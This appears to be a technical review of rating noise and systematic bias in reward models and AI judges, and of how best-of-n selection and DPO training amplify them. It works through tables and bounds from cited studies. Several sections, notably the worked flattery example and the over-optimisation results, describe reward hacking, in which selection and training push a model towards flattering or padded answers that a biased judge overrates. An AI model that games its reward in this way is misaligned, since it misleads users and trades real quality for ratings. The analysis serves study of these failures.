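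Reward models are much less accurate when they are scored against human preferences. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares its own reward models with published ones on several benchmarks. On the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, all of them scored between 57 and 68 per cent, although one of the models at the low end scored 94 per cent on the original RewardBench. Part of this error comes from the labels, because the people who supplied them also disagree with each other.

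These accuracy figures cannot separate random noise from systematic error, but rating the same response repeatedly can isolate at least one random component of the error.

### How often does a judge contradict itself?

An AI judge can give a different verdict when it sees the same responses again. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models as judges three times each. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On MT-Bench conversations, where the judge picks one of two models or declares a tie, alpha ranged from 0.27 for Llama 3.1 to 0.56 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61 per cent of the examples.

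In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 comparisons 50 times. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict. A few comparisons that were close to a coin toss raised this average, and the median was 4 per cent for one judge and 6 per cent for the other. The average is probably higher than it would be for typical pairs, because Yagubyan deliberately chose responses of similar quality. It is also partly a result of position effects, because the order of the responses changed at random between trials.

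Small numerical differences between runs on a cloud service can change a judge's verdict even at a sampling temperature of zero, which should in principle make the judge repeat itself exactly. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times at temperature zero. The table shows the flip rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, alongside the results of the other two studies.

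| Study | Judge | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen 3 | Sampling on | Same verdict in all three runs for 61% of examples |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | Temperature 1 | 13.6% of verdicts against the majority |
| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Temperature 0 | 4.9% flip rate |
| Ayyagari | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Temperature 0 | 5–10% flip rate |
| Ayyagari | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Temperature 0 | 0.13% flip rate |

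For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the flip rate rose to about 40 per cent on the comparisons where it gave inconsistent verdicts. The noise is therefore concentrated on close pairs, as expected if a fixed amount of random error were added to each response's reward. These judges date from 2024 and 2025. A stronger judge is not necessarily more consistent, since the smaller Claude model's verdicts were far more repeatable than the larger model's.

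### Noise that repetition doesn't reveal

A judge can also make the same mistake about a response every time. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, separated this error from repeat noise by having 12 models each score 977 Portuguese student essays three times. Differences in quality between essays on the same prompt accounted for 56.7 per cent of the variance in scores, and differences in the judges' strictness accounted for another 16.7 per cent. Strictness doesn't affect a single judge's ranking, because a strict judge marks every essay down by about the same amount.

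Two other components can change the ranking. Disagreements between judges about particular essays made up 14.3 per cent of the variance, and variation between repeated scores made up 7.8 per cent. For a single score from a single judge, the two together are 39 per cent as large as the variance in essay quality. This is well below the Gaussian example, where noise and quality had equal variances, but student essays vary widely in quality. If the standard deviation of quality among one model's responses to a prompt were half that of the essays, with the same errors, the noise variance would be larger than the variance in quality.

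More repeats from the same judge would reduce the 39 per cent to 25 per cent at best. A panel of different judges could reduce it further, because their disagreements about particular essays would also average out. Neither method removes mistakes that the judges share. Each judge's scores correlated at only 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores, which were themselves imperfect.

### Averaging repeated ratings

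If the noise is independent between repeats, averaging k ratings divides its variance by k. In the Gaussian example, averaging four ratings per response instead of one raises the average true reward of the best of eight from 1.01 to 1.27, and the share of random pairs ranked correctly from 75 to 85 per cent.

Spreading the same number of ratings over more responses can raise the reward further. With 32 ratings, the calculated average true reward is 1.27 for eight responses rated four times each, 1.44 for sixteen rated twice and 1.46 for 32 rated once. Sixteen responses rated twice may be the most efficient choice, since each extra response also has to be generated.

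Majority votes help in the same way when a judge compares pairs. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested their judges on whether summaries agreed with the source text. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy from 59.1 to 61.4 per cent for Llama 3.1, from 69.8 to 72.3 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and from 79.4 to 80.6 for Qwen 3. Turning off sampling made the judges repeatable but slightly less accurate than an average single run. Without sampling, a judge repeats the same error on every run, so repeated runs can't average it out.

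Close comparisons need many more votes. In Yagubyan's data, a majority needed 11 votes on average to have a 95 per cent chance of matching the majority of all 50 trials, and 15 for the least stable comparisons. Collecting that many votes for every pair would be expensive, so it makes sense to do so only for pairs where the first few votes disagree.

A judge's probabilities for each grade can replace some repeated ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model that gives a probability for each possible grade instead of a single number. The average of this distribution has no noise from sampling a grade, and a wide distribution indicates that the grade is uncertain.

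A stable rating can still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) averages three scores from each of two small open judges, and reports the judges' repeatability separately from their agreement with people. Sunkavalli tested whether the average of three scores could match trained human raters on four sets of English essays. On three of the four sets, the best judge's error was larger than the difference between two human raters.

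### Dropping near-ties

Errors are most likely when two responses are close in quality. Sun and colleagues assume only that the probability of a correct label rises with the reward gap, from one half towards one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a longer version of their paper, simulates labels that are correct with probability σ(cΔr), where Δr is the size of the gap and c sets the quality of the labels. At c = 0 the labels are random, and as c grows their accuracy approaches 100%. Adding Gumbel noise of scale 1/c to each response's rating gives exactly this rule.

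A developer can therefore remove many errors by dropping pairs with similar ratings. In the Gaussian example with two responses per prompt, dropping the half of the pairs with the smallest rating difference raises accuracy from 75 to 87.5 per cent. Keeping only the quarter with the largest difference raises it to about 94 per cent. Pace and colleagues filtered their pairs this way, using the judge's confidence, and also dropped responses that the base policy was unlikely to write. They report that both steps improved the reward model.

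The filter also changes the gaps that a model learns. When two responses have true rewards one unit apart, the better one wins 76 per cent of comparisons without a filter, which gives a learned gap of 1.15. With the filter that drops half of all pairs, it wins 89 per cent of the remaining comparisons, and the learned gap rises to 2.12. The preference looks stronger than it is because the filter has discarded the cases where the judge was unsure.

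Sun and colleagues give a statistical reason to keep some close pairs. A small error in an estimated win rate hardly changes the reward gap when the win rate is near 50 per cent, but changes it a lot near 100 per cent. An error of half a percentage point changes the gap by 0.02 at a win rate of 50 per cent and by about 0.5 at 99 per cent. Near-ties are therefore useful for estimating how much better one response is than the other, even though their labels are unreliable.

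### DPO losses for noisy labels

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) keep the pairs and change the loss in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. They also show what standard DPO learns from reversed pairs. If the first of two responses appears as the positive in a share q of their comparisons, the best-fitting gap is log(q/(1 − q)). Suppose a tenth of labels are reversed at random. A pair with a true preference of 99 per cent then has q = 0.892, and its learned gap falls from 4.6 to 2.1. For a true preference of 60 per cent, the gap falls only from 0.41 to 0.32. Uniform reversals mainly shrink the large gaps, and at this rate no gap can exceed log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2.

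Two of the corrections that Qu and colleagues survey use an assumed reversal rate ε. If ℓ(g) is the usual loss −log σ(g), where g is the learned gap in favour of the labelled positive, the losses are

cDPO: (1 − ε)ℓ(g) + εℓ(−g)

rDPO: [(1 − ε)ℓ(g) − εℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2ε)

The first treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε instead of as certain, which discourages extreme gaps. The second subtracts the expected effect of the reversals, so its average loss over noisy labels equals the ordinary loss over clean ones.

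When one response is always truly better and a tenth of the labels are reversed, standard DPO learns a gap of 2.2 and cDPO one of 1.5, while rDPO has no finite optimum, just like standard DPO with exact ratings. Perfectly correcting for noise in best-of-n pairs can therefore bring back the unbounded gaps that the noise had prevented. If the aim is to learn from a judge who chooses partly at random, the reversed pairs are part of the target and a developer shouldn't correct for them.

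Other methods avoid assuming a single fixed noise rate. Dr.DPO optimises for robustness to changes in how the pairs are weighted, and ROPO reduces the influence of uncertain pairs and filters out those that look noisy. Qu and colleagues train a small network to weight each pair. Since clean labels are often unavailable, they judge the weights by whether the model's preference stays the same after a prompt is translated into Chinese and back. In their tests on summaries and dialogue, the method's advantage over other DPO variants was largest at medium and high noise rates.

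Those tests reversed labels at random, so a pair with an obvious winner was as likely to be wrong as a near-tie. Noise in the ratings of best-of-n pairs mostly reverses the close ones, and it may reverse few pairs when the negative is the lowest-rated response. An ε estimated from random pairs would then be too high. In the Gaussian example, 25 per cent of random pairs are reversed, but only 4 per cent of best-versus-worst pairs from a batch of eight are. A developer would therefore need to measure the rate on the pairs used for training.

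## What do systematic rating errors do?

A systematic rating error raises the rating of the same kind of response wherever it appears. For example, a reward model may favour long or heavily formatted answers on every prompt, or an AI judge may consistently reward flattery. Drawing more samples makes best-of-n more likely to select such a response, and training on the selected responses teaches the model to write more like them. Random errors of the same size do much less damage because they don't favour any particular kind of response.

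### Flattery as an example

Suppose 5 per cent of the base policy's responses flatter the user, and these all deserve a grade of 3 out of 10. The true grades of the other responses are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The judge grades those responses correctly but gives every flattering one a 10. The positive sample is then flattering whenever at least one of the n responses is, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

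The last column of the table gives the calculated result of DPO with β = 0.1, unlimited data, and negatives drawn independently from the base policy.

| n | Flattering share of positives | Judge's average grade for positives | Average true grade of positives | Flattering share after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 5% | 5.3 | 4.9 | – |
| 2 | 10% | 7.0 | 6.3 | 43% |
| 8 | 34% | 9.3 | 6.9 | 96% |
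| 64 | 96% | 9.99 | 3.3 | over 99.99% |

The average true grade of the positives peaks at 7.1 when n = 5 and then falls, while the judge's grade keeps rising. At n = 64 the positives are worse than the base policy's average response.

DPO amplifies the rating error because it raises the odds in the data to the power 1/β. With n = 8, a third of the positive samples flatter the user, but nearly all of the trained model's responses do, and their average true grade is about 3.3.

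Now suppose the judge gives a 10 to a random 5 per cent of responses each time, rather than consistently overrating any one kind. A third of the best-of-eight positives are still selected because of a mistaken rating. But good and bad responses are equally likely to receive one, so a response's chance of becoming a positive still rises with its true grade. The same DPO calculation gives a model with an average true grade above 9.8.

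More data reduces the effect of random rating errors but reinforces systematic ones. If ratings systematically favour flattery, the flattering response is the positive in every same-batch pair with an ordinary response, so DPO widens the gap between their log-probabilities without limit. Flattery is also similar across prompts, so the model can easily learn it as a general habit.

Some recipes partly guard against systematic rating errors. The LLM-jp-4 recipe limits differences in length, which restrains a bias towards long answers. The CantoneseLLM recipe, however, requires the positive to have the longer final answer, which could introduce such a bias.

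### What the highest ratings reveal

The damage in the example depends on the judge giving its very highest grades only to flattering responses. If it instead spread their grades evenly between 9 and 10, a range that good responses also reach, flattering responses would make up 25 per cent of the positives at n = 8, levelling off at 34 per cent as n increases.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe such cases with a single curve. Let u be a response's quantile by rating, and let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at that quantile. Then

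average true reward of the best of n = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

Responses above the 99th percentile receive 8 per cent of the weight in this integral at n = 8 and 47 per cent at n = 64. Rating errors in the top percentile can therefore dominate when n is large, even if they barely change the reward model's average accuracy.

Gui and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the average true reward can't change direction more often than Q does. If Q always rises, taking more samples never lowers the average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* makes the stronger claim that the average has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the ratings and for those above the 99.99th, and 0 for all others. The average for the best of n rises to 0.93 at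 n = 6, falls to 0.05 at around n = 460 and then rises back towards 1.

### Light and heavy tails

The shape of the curve at the top depends on how common very large errors are. A response can have an extremely high rating because it is very good or because the rating error is very large. The table compares two responses, equally likely beforehand, with true rewards of 1 and 0. It gives the odds that a response with a given rating is the better one, for independent errors of scale 1.

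| Rating | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 245 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 30 | over a trillion | 2.7 | 1.1 |

Suppose two responses have the same high rating but one is a unit worse in quality, so its rating must contain one more unit of error. With Gaussian errors, the larger error becomes less likely relative to the smaller one as the rating rises. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, the relative likelihood is the same at every high rating. With Student's t errors, which have heavy tails, a huge error is almost as likely as a slightly larger one, so an extreme rating gives almost no information about quality.

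Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding results for the best of n when true rewards are bounded and errors don't depend on them:

- With Gaussian errors, the average true reward keeps rising towards the maximum.
- With Laplace errors, it stalls at the average of the tilted policy whose λ equals the scale of the errors.
- With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the base policy's average, so any earlier gain disappears.

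The true reward may not fall back until n is large. In simulations with up to 512 samples, it fell back for t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom but was still rising with 30, although all of these distributions are heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues also show that a change confined to the top fraction δ of responses has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. A rating fault in the top 0.1 per cent of responses therefore affects at most 0.8 per cent of best-of-8 positives. But after DPO on those positives with β = 0.1, the model's responses are rated like the best of 71, and the same fault can affect 7 per cent of them.

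*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied the same division for training with a KL penalty. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average rating with almost no KL divergence from the base policy and no gain in true reward. To raise the average rating by c, the policy moves a probability of roughly c/t to responses rated above t. Such responses are not very rare under a heavy tail, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

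Best-of-n can't exploit the tail this easily, because it multiplies the probability of any response by at most n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of tails, the reward best-of-n can reach grows no faster than a power of log n. This limits how far the ratings can rise, but it doesn't guarantee that true reward improves.

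### When bad responses have larger errors

The ratings from actual reward models may have light tails. When Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, to rate 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, the ratings were approximately Gaussian. Light tails would be reassuring if rating errors were independent of quality, but Kwa and colleagues point out that this is probably not true in practice.

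Rating errors can average zero at every level of quality and still undermine the selection. In one example, true rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with true rewards between −1 and 1 have Gaussian rating errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are rated exactly. At extremely high ratings, nearly every response is a mediocre one with a large error, so the average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing with the rating.

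Gui and colleagues prove that if rating errors are Gaussian but their spread varies with true reward, the best of n converges, as n grows, to the level of true reward where the spread is largest. So if the judge is least reliable on bad responses, a large enough n gives worse results than picking at random. In one simulation, this kind of error made true reward fall even though the ratings ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly.

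Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when the decline begins for problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose that ratings of correct and incorrect responses are Gaussian with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct responses have the higher mean but incorrect ones the larger spread, the highest-rated incorrect response catches up at about

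n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the ratings of correct and incorrect responses have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. Lowering the second standard deviation to 1.2 raises n* to about 270,000. The ratings order a correct and an incorrect response properly 71 per cent of the time in the first case and 74 per cent in the second. Pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, is therefore nearly the same for a rater that fails at n = 7 and one that is safe at any practical n.

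### Bounds on the loss

Other researchers bound the loss without assuming a shape for the errors. They measure regret, here the shortfall in average true reward compared with a better policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that, up to a constant factor, the regret of best-of-n is at most

R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √(n · ε²)

R is the highest possible reward, and ε² is the mean squared rating error over the base policy's responses. C, the coverage coefficient, is large when the base policy rarely produces responses that the better policy often produces. The first term falls with n because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows with n because selection from a larger batch is more likely to pick a response that was rated too highly.

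The square root describes the worst case. Suppose one response in n is bad but overrated by e. The mean squared error ε² is then e²/n. But the batch contains such a response about 63 per cent of the time, and choosing it can lower the true reward by about e, which equals √(n · ε²). Huang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors, so a better analysis can't remove the growth with n.

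With grades rescaled from 0 to 1, ε² in the flattery example is 0.0245. The second term is 0.22 at n = 2 and 0.44 at n = 8. At n = 41 it passes 1, the largest possible loss. Even with the best choice of n, the guaranteed regret shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas with the best possible method it shrinks in proportion to ε.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, compare ordinary and soft best of n. They first convert true rewards and ratings to quantiles, so that only differences in ranking count as errors. For soft best of n with choice temperature λ, regret compared with always giving the best response is at most

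√ε_λ · (√C_s + √C_r) + √(2 log(1 + (C_s − 1)/n)) + λ log C_r

C_s is one divided by the base policy's probability of the top-rated response, and C_r is the same quantity for the truly best response. The error measure ε_λ approaches the mean squared error at high λ and the largest squared error as λ approaches zero. The bound for ordinary best of n has the largest squared error in its first term and has no third term. Softening therefore reduces the weight on the worst errors but adds the term λ log C_r, because it sometimes passes over the best response. Its bound is smaller than the one for ordinary best of n when the worst errors are much larger than typical ones.

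A smaller bound doesn't necessarily mean better performance, and these bounds can be very loose. If the top-rated response and the truly best one each have a probability of 0.001, the two square roots of C add up to 63. The bound for ordinary best of n then exceeds 1 unless every rating is within 0.016 of the truth.

The bound from Liu and colleagues concerns stability, meaning how far rating errors can shift the distribution of selected responses. For their exponential-noise version of soft best of n, the KL divergence between selecting by true reward and selecting by rating is at most the smaller of

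(n − 1) · Var(r − s)/λ² and (ω/λ) · tanh(ω/(2λ))

Var(r − s) is the variance of the rating error under the base policy, and ω is the difference between the largest and smallest error. The variance term grows with n − 1, since each extra candidate is another chance for an error to decide the choice, but the other term caps the bound. In the flattery example with λ = 5 grade points, the bound is 0.09 nats at n = 2 and 0.65 at n = 8, and it never exceeds 0.85. With λ = 1, the bound is 2.3 at n = 2 and the cap is 7.0. As λ approaches zero, which gives ordinary best of n, both terms grow without limit and the guarantee disappears.

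### Over-optimisation in experiments

Over-optimisation means that selecting harder for high ratings lowers true reward. The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), which used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of true reward. Smaller reward models were trained on the gold model's preferences, and as optimisation against them continued, the gold reward eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happened despite light tails because errors and quality were not independent.

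*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* used the same design with 12,600 responses to each prompt. The raters had only 44 million parameters, and in some runs a quarter of their training labels were wrong. In several runs the gold reward rose with n and then fell. A separate test made the ratings misleading only for the top 5 per cent of 60,000 responses to one prompt. When n was about 50 or more, a well-tuned soft best of n had a true reward 10 per cent higher than ordinary best of n.

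Huang and colleagues tested much larger batches on problems with known answers. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy, Phi-3-Mini, when four reward models each picked the best of 8,192 responses.

| Reward model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH (harder mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
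| GEMMA-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Accuracy ended below the base policy's only with the smallest reward model, and that model's MMLU result is within the margin of error. With the other reward models, accuracy was still above the base policy's after thousands of samples, although it may have peaked earlier.

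Gui and colleagues also found few failures. On public data with 32 responses per prompt, the very highest ratings were misleading in only a few cases, all of them in code generation. In a test with up to 256 responses, the clearest failure occurred when a reward model was given answers to mathematics problems without the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower at n = 256. Accuracy did not drop significantly when a masked question was put in the usual place, so the unfamiliar format probably mattered more than the missing information.

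These results suggest that a reasonably good reward model can pick the best of 4 or 16 responses to problems with checkable answers without lowering accuracy. They are less reassuring about flattery and length, because a correct answer that is also flattering or needlessly long still gets full marks on a test of correctness.

### When every candidate is bad

Best-of-n always returns a winner, even if the base policy can't write an acceptable response to the prompt. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting judges reject the whole set. Their model gives rejection a reward of zero, so the probability of choosing response i becomes

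exp(rᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(rⱼ))

If four responses each have a reward of −2, the judge rejects all of them 65 per cent of the time, but best-of-four still keeps one as the positive sample.

More samples can make such failures harder to notice. If every response to a prompt is unacceptable but each has a 5 per cent chance of being rated acceptable, the top one will be rated acceptable 34 per cent of the time at n = 8 and 81 per cent at n = 32. Rho and Lee measured this with a small model that wrote positive film reviews and a sentiment classifier that supplied the true reward. Over 1,000 prompts, the number of unacceptable responses rated acceptable rose from 104 at n = 1 to 210 at n = 32, even though the average true reward improved.

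Sampling in two rounds of 16 and requiring a higher rating as samples accumulated reduced the number to 63. The required rating rose from 0.26 after four samples to 0.75 after 32, on a scale where zero marked the limit of acceptability. The average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

DPO can still learn from a positive that is only the better of two poor responses. The greater danger is that systematic rating errors decide which response is chosen on hard prompts. If all eight solutions to a problem are wrong, correctness can't separate them, and the positive may simply be the longest or best formatted. A minimum grade, like the one in the LLM-jp-4 recipe, removes many of these pairs but keeps those whose positives the judge overrates most. Checking answers against a known solution, where one exists, avoids this problem.

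### Does softer selection or a smaller n help?

Using a small n and using soft best of n both limit the damage to the positives. In the flattery example, best-of-two positives are flattering 10 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the best of 64. Soft best of n limits the effect of an error however many samples there are. With λ = 1 grade point and a very large n, 34 per cent of positives flatter the user and the average true grade is 6.9, compared with 3.3 for the ordinary best of 64. With λ = 5, the flattering share falls to 11 per cent, but the average grade falls to 6.2 because soft selection also favours good responses less.

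Much of this protection disappears in training if β is small. Training on soft positives leads to a tilted policy at temperature λβ. At β = 0.1, 84 per cent of this policy's responses are flattering with λ = 1, and 51 per cent are still flattering with λ = 5. Best-of-two positives give 43 per cent at β = 0.1 but only 14 per cent at β = 0.5. A developer worried about a biased judge therefore has to consider β together with n and λ.

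Aminian and colleagues' experiment suggests another limit. A small model, OLMo-2 1B, answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and an AI judge supplied the true reward. With a weak reward model, harmlessness fell at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. But the scores stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 at every setting, while a strong reward model raised them to about 0.8, so most of the possible gain depended on a better reward model.

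If higher-rated responses always have lower true reward, no amount of selection by rating helps. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* points out that the base policy is then the best choice. Liu and colleagues warn that reaching the tilted policy with fewer samples may not help if the ratings define the wrong target.

Some methods adjust the selection using the ratings alone. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the upper tail of the ratings for each prompt and selects more cautiously when there are many high ratings. Yano and colleagues fit two Gaussian distributions to the ratings and stop sampling before the lower-rated group is likely to overtake the higher-rated one. Their method assumes the group with the higher average rating is correct. If the judge consistently overrates flattering responses, they may form that group, and the method would then favour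 them.

Detecting such a bias requires some information about true reward. Gui and colleagues use correctness labels on half of the data to check whether top-rated responses are worse than average. Where this is the case, they choose a limit on n and test it on the other half. In their experiments, this did about as well as a version of soft best of n. For open-ended responses, people who don't share the judge's bias could instead grade a sample of the highest-rated responses.

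## What have training experiments found?

In training experiments, better positive samples usually lead to better models, but using the best of several hundred responses rather than just a very good one makes little difference. The choice of the negative sometimes matters more. Most experiments change both responses in a pair at once or mix responses from several models, so they give only indirect evidence of how well the best of n replaces a random draw from the tilted policy.

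### More samples per prompt

The usual method pairs the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated one, and sampling more responses does not always improve the results. Xiao and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Mistral families. The models answered prompts from UltraFeedback, and ArmoRM, a public reward model, rated the responses. After DPO training, they tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. They mainly report the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

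The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Samples per prompt | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| No DPO training | 23.8% |
| 2 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 42.0% |

The other three models also did better with five samples than with two, by 0.9 to 9 percentage points. Beyond five, one fluctuated, one declined, and one improved slightly before declining. If we treat each question as a win or loss, 805 questions give a standard error of about 1.8 points. The fall from 46.9 to 42.0 per cent is therefore probably real, but differences of one or two points could easily be chance.

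The training loss kept falling as n grew, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. They argue that the difference between the highest and lowest ratings grows with n, so the logistic function in the loss levels off and the training signal weakens. But the DPO loss contains the difference between the model's log-ratios, not between the ratings, and this difference starts at zero for every pair. It seems more likely that the best and worst of several hundred responses differ in obvious ways, so the model can reach a low loss without learning what separates a good response from an average one. This would fit Pukdee and colleagues' argument that best-versus-worst pairs from large batches leave out most of the useful comparisons.

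### The negative causes the decline

To find better pairs, Xiao and colleagues calculated the average and standard deviation of the ratings for each prompt. They picked seven responses: the highest-rated, the lowest-rated, and those closest to the average and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These seven can form 21 pairs, and the researchers trained separate models on each kind of pair, 84 in all.

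Some of the pairings were repeated for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt. These results can be used to separate the effect of the positive sample from that of the negative sample.

| Negative | Highest-rated positive | Positive 2 standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-rated | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 standard deviations below average | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 standard deviation below average | 48.3% | 48.4% |
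| Average | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 42.3% | 35.2% |

When the highest-rated response is the positive, using a negative rated two standard deviations below average instead of the lowest-rated response adds seven points, although both negatives are poor responses. Using a positive rated two standard deviations above average instead of the highest-rated response changes the result by less than three points in either direction, unless the negative is a good response. The decline at large n therefore comes mainly from using the lowest-rated response as the negative.

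The researchers also tried positives three and four standard deviations above the mean and found no difference from using the highest-rated response. This result adds little, because the best of 200 Gaussian ratings is on average only 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The response closest to four standard deviations is therefore almost always the highest-rated one, so the datasets were nearly identical.

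A response two standard deviations above average is about as good as the best of 27. If rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the tilted policy with λ = 0.5 also has an average reward two standard deviations above the base policy's, but 16 per cent of its draws are less than one standard deviation above the base average and another 16 per cent are more than three above. The positives in the experiment have almost none of this spread. The results show that a less extreme positive does no harm, but the experiment did not test positives drawn at random from the tilted policy.

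A softer choice of positive could also lower win rates. When the negative was rated two standard deviations below average, win rates rose with the rating of the positive across several models. A random draw that often picked mediocre responses would lower the average quality of the positives.

Xiao and colleagues' final recipe comes closer to varying n for the positive alone. It always uses the lowest-rated of five random samples as the negative and the highest-rated of all n as the positive. Performance improved in all four models as n rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop in Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. If ratings are Gaussian, the average positive rises from 1.2 to 2.7 standard deviations above the mean over this range.

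The researchers describe the lowest-scoring of five responses as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below average. It is only 1.2 standard deviations below on average, but the table suggests that the difference hardly matters.

### How good does the positive have to be?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of one response in each pair while holding the other fixed. They used Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had undergone supervised fine-tuning but not preference optimisation. They gathered five responses to each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations. They then scored the responses with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a public reward model, and used the scores to label them best, high, medium, low and worst.

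The table gives the averages of three training runs. GSM8K, the school mathematics test, has known answers, so its results don't depend on an AI judge.

| Positive / negative | UltraFeedback: AlpacaEval 2 | UltraFeedback: GSM8K | Open Assistant 2: AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 12.7% | 76.8% | 12.7% |
| Low / worst | 25.8% | 79.3% | 15.2% |
| Medium / worst | 26.7% | 78.6% | 17.0% |
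| High / worst | 30.9% | 79.5% | 17.4% |
| Best / worst | 36.5% | 80.4% | 20.9% |
| Best / low | 34.5% | 80.8% | 19.2% |
| Best / medium | 34.2% | 80.2% | 19.3% |
| Best / high | 33.6% | 79.0% | 19.6% |

On UltraFeedback, raising the quality of the positive from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while changing the negative shifted the score by at most 2.9 points. Better positives usually come with a larger quality gap between positive and negative, so Pan and colleagues also tested the two effects separately. Better positives added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, whereas widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the positives were identical.

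The choice of negative seems to have mattered less here than in the results of Xiao and colleagues, where it made a difference of seven points. This may be because the worst of five responses is far less extreme than the worst of 400. In both studies, a wide range of moderately poor negatives gave similar results.

The five responses also came from different sources, including models other than the one being trained. The best response may therefore contain knowledge or habits that the base policy lacks, whereas best-of-n can only select from the base policy's own responses. The experiment shows that the quality of the positive sample matters, but it can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of learning from other models.

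Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same Tulu model and trained one version on the original UltraFeedback pairs. For another version, they replaced the positives with best-of-n responses from the Tulu model itself, chosen by a smaller Skywork reward model. They then generated new positives with this improved model and trained it again.

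The model trained on best-of-n positives beat the one trained on the original pairs in 52.7 per cent of comparisons, a modest gain. The second round also brought modest gains, beating the first in 52.1 per cent of comparisons and the original in 58.6 per cent. The original positives came from other models, so the experiment compares the model's own best responses with existing data, rather than the best of n responses with a random one.

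### Choosing what to compare

Kim and colleagues use best-of-n differently in their theoretical analysis. They pair the best of n responses with a fresh sample, then choose the positive at random using a Bradley–Terry model, so the odds between any two responses still depend only on their rewards. The best fit is therefore the ordinary tilted policy at every n, and selection changes only which comparisons the data contain.

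Researchers analysed a simple model in which the response is a single number and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target. They found that best-of-n selection makes comparisons more informative when the model is far from the target. They calculated the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the model's parameters. With n = 8 and a target many standard deviations away, each pair gives about 1.7 times as much information as two random samples. When the model is already centred on the target, each pair gives only about half as much information as two random samples.

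The paper's approximation for distant targets gives a much larger benefit, but it assumes a batch large enough to contain a response near the target. At a distance of five standard deviations, such a batch would need millions of samples.

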